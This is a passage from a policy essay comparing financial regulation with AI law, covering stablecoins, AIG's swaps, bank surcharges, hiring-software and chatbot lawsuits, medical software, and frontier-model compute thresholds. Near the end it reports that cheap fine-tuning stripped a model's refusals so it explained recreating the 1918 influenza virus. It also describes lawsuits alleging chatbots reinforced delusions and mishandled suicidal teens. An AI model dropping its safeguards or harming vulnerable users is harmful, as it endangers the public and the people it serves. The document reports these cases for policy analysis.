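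The required capital could be very small. The main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), proposed a minimum of $5 million in February 2026, with the rest depending on the issuer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes Stablecoin Issuer Regulation, Finalizes Rule on National Trust Banks Authority* (2026). For an issuer with $50 billion of tokens, $5 million would cover a loss of 0.01% of its reserves, compared with 3%, or $1.5 billion, under the EU rule. Regulators can require far more than the minimum from a large issuer, but the amount matters because, as the USDC episode showed, even an issuer that makes no loans can lose money it keeps in a bank.

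The FSB (2025) reviewed national rules and listed insufficient capital requirements among the critical gaps. It also warned that a run on stablecoins could force issuers to sell their reserves quickly and disrupt the market for short-term government debt. Stablecoins were worth just under $290 billion in August 2025.

The ban on paying interest is a special burden on stablecoin issuers, since banks may pay interest on their accounts. Congress imposed it because banks feared losing deposits, which they use to make loans. But a stablecoin is arguably more like a money-market fund than a bank account. Both are backed by short-term government debt and let customers withdraw on demand, and the fund passes the interest on to its customers. If stablecoins should be treated like money-market funds, the ban protects banks from a competitor. Its defenders can reply that people use stablecoins to make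 payments, and that a coin that also paid interest would draw money out of small local banks faster than any fund does.

The GENIUS Act bars only stablecoin issuers from paying interest, so crypto exchanges could still offer customers a return on the coins they held. According to Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026), the OCC's final rule in October 2026 bars exchanges from paying customers simply for holding or using a stablecoin, but the agency will judge other rewards case by case. The agency dropped an earlier proposal to presume such arrangements illegal unless the company showed otherwise. The American Bankers Association objected that the change preserved the status quo for crypto platforms. A Senate bill would ask whether a reward is "economically or functionally equivalent" to bank interest, which is a better test than the name of the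 reward or the type of company that pays it.

### What the exemption for swaps cost

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or the chance that a borrower defaults. A trader who buys wheat futures on a Chicago exchange must post margin, a cash deposit against losses, and add to it if prices move against the trader. Two banks could agree on a nearly identical contract privately, or "over the counter," and in the 1990s it was unclear whether the exchange rules covered such contracts. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 settled the question by exempting most private derivatives between large, sophisticated parties.

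The argument for the exemption was that professionals could look after themselves. That was a relevant difference for rules meant to protect small investors from fraud. But margin also protects people outside the contract, because a trader who can't pay may bring down the firms that were counting on the money. The sophistication of the two parties doesn't protect anyone else from that risk.

The face value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide, which greatly overstates what the parties could lose, grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to about $673 trillion in June 2008. One of the biggest sellers was a unit of the insurance company AIG that specialized in credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a bond defaults. This is very close to insurance, but insurers have to set aside reserves against claims, and AIG's unit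 didn't.

By the end of 2007, AIG had sold protection on more than $500 billion of debt. About $78 billion of that covered complex securities, many of them backed by subprime mortgages. Its contracts typically required it to hand over cash if those securities lost value or if its own credit rating fell. A 20% fall in the value of $78 billion of securities could create a demand for up to $15.6 billion, even if no bond had defaulted. Rating agencies downgraded AIG on September 15, 2008, the day Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion the next day, and the government's total commitment eventually reached about $182 billion. The government had recovered all its money by the end of 2012, with a profit of roughly $23 billion, but in 2008 it could not be sure it would.

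The exemption was only part of the cause. AIG's life insurance companies, which state regulators supervised, also lost about $21 billion by lending out securities and investing the cash in mortgage debt. Ambac, a bond insurer that had to hold reserves, went bankrupt in 2010 after insuring similar securities. So ordinary insurance rules would not necessarily have saved AIG. Requiring margin from the first day would probably have helped more, because AIG would have needed cash up front for each swap and would likely have sold fewer.

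Congress largely ended the exemption in 2010. Standard swaps now generally go through a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller and collects margin from both. An airline that uses swaps only to protect itself against rising fuel prices can still opt out of clearing. Unlike the 2000 exemption, this one depends on why a company is trading, which is somewhat related to how much danger its trading creates.

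### Why the same loan can carry a different risk

AIG's swaps were also dangerous because other firms depended on AIG. If a small hedge fund had sold one of the same contracts and failed, few people outside the deal would have noticed. Restoy makes a similar point about lending. Suppose two companies each make $100 million of identical mortgages and lose $10 million on them. The first raised all of its money from shareholders, who are now $10 million poorer. The second raised $5 million from shareholders and $95 million from depositors. It is insolvent, and its depositors have good reason to rush to withdraw their money, which may frighten the customers of other banks.

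A rule on mortgages, such as a limit on how much a family may borrow against a house, treats all lenders alike, however they fund their loans. To make a lender with riskier funding safer, a regulator also has to look at that funding. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022) use this difference to distinguish two kinds of rule. An activity-based rule constrains one activity by reference to that activity alone, whoever does it, while an entity-based rule constrains the combination of activities inside one firm. They argue that activity-based rules work better when the activity itself can fail, as when a payment system goes down, and that entity-based rules work better when the danger is that a firm will fail and stop providing its services.

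Both papers come from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, and both reject the idea that regulators should replace rules for firms with rules for activities. Restoy wants uniform rules for consumer protection and money laundering, because these rules serve the same purpose whatever type of firm provides the service. They are already mostly uniform on paper, though supervisors seem to apply them more strictly to banks. For financial stability, Restoy favors more rules for firms, including large technology companies that sell financial services, because the failure of one such company could interrupt many services at once. Borio and colleagues add that even a rule for an activity may have to be stricter for a company that handles a large share of all payments. Regulators sometimes have to choose between treating competitors equally and keeping the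 financial system stable.

The GENIUS Act bases its stablecoin rules on both activity and size. Its basic rules apply to anyone who issues a stablecoin, but a state-regulated issuer with more than $10 billion of tokens must normally move under federal oversight or stop issuing new tokens. Issuers above $50 billion must publish audited accounts.

### The surcharge on the largest banks

The clearest entity-based rule in finance is the extra capital that regulators require from about 30 global systemically important banks. The international standard sets this surcharge between 1% and 3.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by riskiness, though no bank faced the top rate in 2025. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a 2.5% surcharge needs $25 billion more in shareholder equity, even if its loans are identical to those of a smaller bank.

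Regulators set the surcharge with a score that combines a bank's size, its ties to other financial firms, its cross-border business, its complexity and how hard it would be to replace. The Federal Reserve calculates a second score that accounts for unstable short-term borrowing, and applies whichever surcharge is higher. In 2025, JPMorgan Chase's surcharge was 4.5%.

The Federal Reserve's reasoning follows the p × H formula from the reactor example, with H now standing for what a bank's failure costs everyone else. Suppose a regional bank has a 0.5% chance of a failure that would cost $20 billion, for an expected cost of $100 million. If a giant bank's failure would cost $100 billion, its chance of failing has to be 0.1% for the expected cost to be the same. The regulator lowers that chance by requiring extra capital, so holding both banks to the same expected harm to others means giving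 them different rules.

The estimates of H are rough because few giant banks have failed, and nobody can say precisely how much capital cuts p from 0.5% to 0.1%. But because the score is published, a bank can see how to lower its surcharge. In 2015 JPMorgan cut certain deposits by more than $200 billion and reduced other activities that counted toward its score, which lowered its expected surcharge from 4.5% to 3.5%. The rule was meant to encourage such reductions, though they can also look like gaming the formula.

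### MetLife goes to court

Regulators had no comparable formula for firms that weren't banks. After AIG nearly failed, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators, and let it place a nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision if the firm's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The council designated MetLife, the largest American life insurer, in December 2014, and MetLife sued.

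In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down MetLife's designation. Under its own guidance, the council was supposed to consider how likely a company was to get into trouble, but it assumed that MetLife was in trouble and examined what would follow. It also assumed that MetLife's failure would badly damage other firms without properly estimating their losses, and it refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed, then dropped the case in 2018. By the end of that year the council had released all four companies it had ever designated under this power, including AIG.

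The MetLife decision is good evidence that singling out firms can be arbitrary. The council could reasonably answer that it cannot know in advance how a giant insurer would fail, and that nobody had predicted the details of AIG's collapse. That excuses some guesswork about probability, but it doesn't explain why the council skipped a step it had promised to take. Any proposal to regulate the largest AI developers as firms would face the same demand for evidence about each one.

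Critics also worry that special rules entrench the firms they single out. Lenders might treat a designation as a promise of rescue and charge the firm less than its smaller rivals. But the designated companies didn't act as if they had gained an advantage. MetLife went to court to escape its designation, and General Electric's finance arm sold most of its business to shed its own. A capital surcharge also falls only on the largest firms, so it does little to keep small ones out.

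The worry is stronger for rules about who may enter a market. Under the GENIUS Act, a public company whose main business isn't finance needs unanimous approval from the Treasury secretary and the heads of two bank regulators to issue a stablecoin, while a bank's subsidiary needs only its usual regulator's approval. Lawmakers have reasons to be careful about letting a retailer or a social network issue money, including what it might do with customers' payment data, but the rule also shields banks from some of their strongest potential competitors.

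Size thresholds can also miss a dangerous firm. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face the Federal Reserve's tougher rules from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in 2023, and the government protected every depositor because it judged the failure a serious danger to the financial system. The tougher rules might not have saved the bank, because it had lost heavily on long-term bonds as interest rates rose, and its supervisors had noticed some of its problems but acted too slowly.

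## AI products under general law

Most AI products have no specialist regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the Federal Reserve. When a hiring program or a chatbot hurts someone in the United States, the victim mostly has to rely on laws that apply to every business, such as those on discrimination, fraud, negligence and defective products. One version of the parity argument is that these laws are enough.

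### The case for existing law

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that courts have already punished lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that an AI had invented, under professional rules much older than the software. It also quotes federal officials' 2023 statement that there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books." *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that there should be no AI regulation at all because the law already bars killing people, whether with a hammer, a car or a machine that runs AI.

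The International Center for Law & Economics gives the fullest economic reasoning in its *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*. Like Dickinson, the center worries that legislators must guess how a technology will develop. It says the likely result is "targeting errors," rules that forbid harmless uses and miss harmful ones. Waiting therefore has value, since a regulator who waits can write a better rule. The center also argues that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. If a law requires $200,000 of legal work a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $2 million in sales but negligible for Microsoft.

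The center cites commercial spaceflight as its model for waiting to regulate. In 2004 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to license launches but mostly barred it from setting rules to protect passengers until companies had flown more. Congress has extended that ban several times, and it now runs to 2028. The comparison leaves out who bears the risk. Space tourists sign a form that lists the dangers, and the government still protects people on the ground. Job applicants rejected by a program have signed no such form and often don't know that a program was involved.

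Both Cato and the center also want to relax existing laws that fit AI badly. General Motors asked in January 2018 for an exemption from car safety standards that assume a human driver. Regulators took 15 months to seek public comment on the petition, and the company withdrew it in 2020. So people who say existing law is enough usually also ask to change some of it. Their requests are often reasonable, since a self-driving car, for example, doesn't need a brake pedal, but each change needs its own evidence that people will be as safe as before.

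### A job application rejected at 1:50 a.m.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through websites that ran on Workday software and was rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023.

American law forbids hiring tests that screen out a protected group at a much higher rate than others, even unintentionally, unless the employer can justify the test. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognized it in 1971, in a case about a power company's diploma and aptitude-test requirements. If a hiring tool, whether a paper test or a machine-learning model, passes 50% of men and 30% of women, women pass at 60% of the men's rate, below the 80% that federal guidelines have long treated as a warning sign.

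It was less clear that the law applied to Workday, which was not the employer. The statutes cover employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer, and Workday argued that it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. She considered the function that employers delegated, regardless of whether a person or a program performed it, much as the FCC had done with 911 calls.

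Lin also explained that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire. She asked Workday's lawyers about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyers conceded that employers who didn't know could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agent liability, then, nobody would be liable for it. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it discriminated intentionally, but let the disparate impact claims go ahead.

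The ruling is good evidence for the existing-law view, since a word in old statutes covered a technology their drafters never imagined. Proving the claim has been much harder. To calculate pass rates, the plaintiffs need to know who applied, who passed, and which group each person belonged to. In May 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to supply either of the two best sources, its own bias tests and the applicant records. The tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and the records belonged to the employers. Some of those employers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday.

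CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the second part of that ruling almost entirely to the wording of Workday's customer contracts. Any other vendor can use the same wording.

Workday is now using the missing data in its defense. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 the company asked her to break up the group, saying there was "no evidence" that its AI had scored most of them. It also said the plaintiffs' expert never analyzed age because the data didn't include it. Workday is right that someone whom no algorithm scored has no claim. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500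 that had not. This argument is weaker, because most applications fail at any employer, and a list of failures can't be used to compare pass rates.

The hearing on March 9, 2027 matters because few applicants could win alone. If a biased tool lowered the chance of getting a job by one percentage point for each of 100,000 older applicants, about 1,000 of them would lose a job they would otherwise have had, but none could show that they were among the 1,000.

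Federal enforcement has weakened. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission backed Mobley's argument in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact cases. Two federal appeals courts have also ruled that employees, but not job applicants, can bring such claims over age discrimination. Lin disagreed in March 2026, according to HR Dive, and in July refused to let Workday appeal the point early. An older applicant's protection from a biased program can therefore depend on which court hears the case, as it can with a biased paper test.

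### Is a chatbot a product?

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the company behind the app.

Her case depended partly on whether the app was a product. A manufacturer is normally liable for injuries from a defective product however careful it was, while someone who sues over a book or a service usually has to prove carelessness. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court said that aviation charts, which earlier cases had treated as products, were different because they were more like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do its job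 might be a product too.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." This distinction works well for a defect such as a missing age check but less well for the conversation itself, because a chatbot's words come from the way its developers trained it, and a plaintiff can describe almost any sentence as the result of a design choice.

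Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Its brief, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, cited many cases in which courts dismissed similar suits against media companies, including some over a child's suicide. Conway said that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage," according to the Free Speech Center, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. FIRE, a free-speech group, called her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. That criticism is fair, because a listener's right to hear something doesn't obviously depend on whether a person composed it. A company that fears liability for every dark conversation might also refuse to discuss suicide at all, even with people who would benefit from talking. But a duty to check ages, or to respond when a child describes a plan to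 die, restricts much less speech than a ban on the topic.

No appeals court ruled on the case. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle, and the judge dismissed the suit, leaving 90 days to finish the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement can compensate a family, but it sets no precedent for other families or companies.

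The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If true, this helps their case, because American courts often require plaintiffs to show that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

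By February 2026, a California court had grouped twelve product liability cases against OpenAI, some of them over delusions that ChatGPT allegedly reinforced (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit against the company over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

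Juries will struggle to decide how much a chatbot contributed to a death that may have had many causes. But they will have more evidence than in the old cases about songs and games, because the company's logs record what the user wrote and how the chatbot replied.

### Medical software that changes after approval

Medicine is a good example of a regulator adapting an old law to AI. The FDA reviews medical devices before they go on sale, and a maker normally needs another review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That works for a pacemaker, but a program that looks for tumors in scans can improve every time its developer retrains it on new images. Reviewing each version would keep doctors on an older, less accurate one.

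In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and the risks they could bring. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release any version that satisfies it.

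A scan reader might find 90% of tumors and wrongly flag 10% of healthy patients. Its plan might allow the developer to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, with a test on 2,000 scans kept out of the training data. A version that finds 92% and flags 9% can go straight to hospitals. One that finds 94% but flags 15% can't, because many more healthy people would have needless follow-up tests. Using the software on children would be a new purpose outside the plan and would need a new application.

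The International Center for Law & Economics would go further and have the FDA approve a manufacturer's whole system for testing and monitoring, then let the manufacturer improve its products within set limits. The agency tried something similar between 2017 and 2022 with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to run such a program.

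The FDA's rules also depend on what a product is for, so in practice they don't cover some medical software. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, did not have FDA clearance for a tool it distributed to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When University of Michigan researchers tested the tool on their hospital's patients in 2021, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Hospitals had no independent review from which they could have learned this.

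### Europe eases the burden of proof

The European Union has done more than the United States to update its general law. Its 1985 directive on product liability made producers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. A revised directive, which applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026, covers software whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. Makers are also liable for defects that their own later updates introduce.

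The bigger change is in how victims prove their case. Suppose Anna uses an app that calculates insulin doses with AI. One night it recommends far too much, and she is hospitalized with dangerously low blood sugar and has losses of €40,000. She has to prove that the app was defective, that she was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. Her phone shows the dose, but the maker has the test results, the update history and other users' complaints.

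Under the new directive, Anna first has to make her claim plausible, which her phone and hospital records should do. The court can then order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the maker refuses, or if Anna shows that the app broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that the app was defective. Once the defect is established, the court also presumes causation, because low blood sugar is the typical result of too much insulin. If the maker hands over everything and experts still can't explain the dose, she needs to show only that a defect was likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that she entered the wrong weight.

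In an invented example, Anna would receive €40,000 if she won, but she needs an expert report on the model that costs €30,000. With a 30% chance of winning, she can expect €12,000, so she won't sue. If the new rules cut the cost of the report to €10,000 and raise her chance to 60%, she can expect €24,000, and she will. Some makers of sound products will now pay for accidents they didn't cause, because they kept poor records. That is a drawback, but a maker can keep logs for far less than a patient would spend reconstructing them.

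The directive would also help a family like Sewell Setzer's in one respect, because it covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury. But it doesn't cover information alone. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product after its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that its product is like that newspaper, and European judges would then face the same question Judge Conway did.

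Discrimination is outside the directive too. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, from 2022, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, including claims over biased hiring software. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. EU equality law still gives rejected applicants some help, because the employer must disprove discrimination once an applicant has shown facts that suggest it. But applicants have no general right to the hiring data that would supply those facts.

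### Harms without a regulator

General law works well when the harm is familiar and the victim knows whom to blame. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed, applied the ordinary law of negligent misstatement, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. Air Canada could afford that, but not every defendant can afford the damages it owes, as the reactor example showed.

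Companion chatbots fit less well into existing regulation. The FDA covers software that its maker intends as treatment, so an app sold as entertainment falls outside its authority even if a teenager uses it as a therapist. The Consumer Product Safety Commission mainly deals with physical goods. The Federal Trade Commission can punish deceptive or unfair practices, but it doesn't check products before release. In September 2025, it demanded information from seven companies that offer companion chatbots.

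California responded that year with a law that covers only companion chatbots. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know are minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Injured users can sue. The objection that technology-specific laws require guessing the future has little force here, because courts had already seen the harm this law addresses and no existing regulator was responsible for it.

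### Colorado's broad law

Colorado tried a much more general approach in 2024. Its AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and companies that used them also had to assess each system's impact.

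The law's definition of AI was loose, and the AEI article objected that it would be hard to exclude a light switch. But the main duties applied only to systems that influenced important decisions. The more practical worry was ordinary software. For example, a landlord who ranked tenants with a simple scoring formula could not easily tell whether the law applied.

Colorado's original AI Act never took full effect. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, and xAI challenged it in court. The attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement in the meantime, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), and President Trump singled the law out for criticism in a December 2025 order. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026. It drops the impact assessments and replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "automated decision-making technology," according to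 Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Companies will owe people transparency and certain rights when a tool "materially influences" a decision the law covers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

The new wording avoids arguments about what counts as AI, but it still doesn't cover identical decisions made by people. Colorado will require disclosure if a program rejects a tenant. If a clerk rejects the same tenant for the same bad reason, the discrimination laws apply but the new rights don't. Defenders of the law can answer that one clerk affects one building, while one program may reject people across the state and repeat the same mistake each time. That supports stricter testing for widely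 used programs, but it doesn't explain why only a tenant rejected by a program should learn the reason.

Laws that depend on how much a tool contributed to a decision are also easy to avoid. Since 2023, New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, but employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. Researchers checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit.

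The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, lets people see and dispute the reports that outside companies compile about them, however those reports are produced. An employer who plans to reject someone because of such a report must first give them a copy. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which sells software that ranks candidates, arguing that its scores are reports under this law. If they win, applicants across the country could see and correct the information the software relied on, without a law specific to AI.

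## Laws written for the most capable models

Colorado's new law will apply when a company uses a program to help make decisions about people. The European Union and three American states have also written laws that apply earlier, when a company trains a very large model, however customers later use it. These laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and mostly address rare but severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

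All of these laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Developers count this computation in operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs while it adjusts the model. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ operations, and the states' is 10²⁶. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. A company with 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

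### What Europe and the states require

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to document it, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, try to make the model misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. A provider can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk.

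These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It says that its AI Office spent that year advising providers on compliance, and that most of the relevant providers signed a voluntary code of practice. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order changes and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

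In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost even though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. State bills then shifted from liability toward transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

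SB 53, a transparency law Newsom signed in September 2025, still uses a size threshold. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases such a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Any such company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. Brookings, another think tank, calls this the law's core requirement. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but doesn't require any particular level of safety, so a company can comply by promising little and keeping its promises.

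The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have barred companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended version follows California's approach. Illinois adopted that approach, with some additions, in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

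| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Test for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
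| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, pay for a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties differ far more than the duties do. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could owe the EU up to $300 million, but a first violation in any of the three states would cost it at most $1 million.

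The biggest difference among the state laws is that Illinois requires an audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. It also says that Anthropic and OpenAI did not lobby against the Illinois bill. Auditors will check only whether a company follows its own framework, so the audit will be of little use if the framework is vague.

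### Congress has not decided

No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier models. Developers want Congress to preempt state laws with one national law, since they sell the same model in every state. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, because an executive order can't override them by itself.

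The Trump administration has relied on voluntary agreements. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI updated earlier deals, according to the CHRO Association, a group for human resources executives. In June Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers may choose whether to submit their models for review. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final order shortened the requested access before release from 90 days in an earlier draft to a month.

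Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years but not state laws on AI use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, called it the best federal proposal so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

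The same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A company that also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergo a yearly audit.
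- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a federally licensed verifier, with access to its unredacted records at any time.

The federal minimum requirements would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audit. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. Defying the order could cost a company $10 million a day for each violation. In exchange, states could no longer impose their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, rules on how people use AI and laws protecting children.

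The bill looks unlikely to pass in this Congress. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

### What a compute threshold measures

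A compute threshold resembles the megawatt thresholds for large electricity customers, but megawatts directly measure the burden a customer puts on the grid. Training compute only roughly indicates what a model can do, which in turn only roughly indicates how dangerous it is.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company knows whether a model will exceed it before training starts, when it can't yet test the finished model. Large training runs also need chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide, and few companies can afford them.

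The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, however. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut it by about two-thirds each year for language models. At that pace, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in two years, and state law would no longer cover it even though it would be just as capable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests. DeepSeek had built it on a model that took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a thirtieth of the states' threshold.

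Developers can also make a model more capable after training by using more computation when someone runs it. A model can work on a problem for hours, or try it a thousand times and keep the best answer, and none of that counts toward the training total. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, passes on much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The original RAISE Act tried to address distillation by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the process cost more than $5 million.

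Removing a model's protections takes even less training. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment on a model that Meta had trained, at an estimated cost of $5 million, to refuse dangerous requests. MIT researchers spent about $200 on further training, and the model stopped refusing to explain how to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. No compute threshold could catch a change that small, so the duty has to fall on whoever releases a model that others can modify.

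A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train models that are years behind the best ones. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds by rule, which would solve that problem, but its summary includes no power to lower them when training becomes more efficient.

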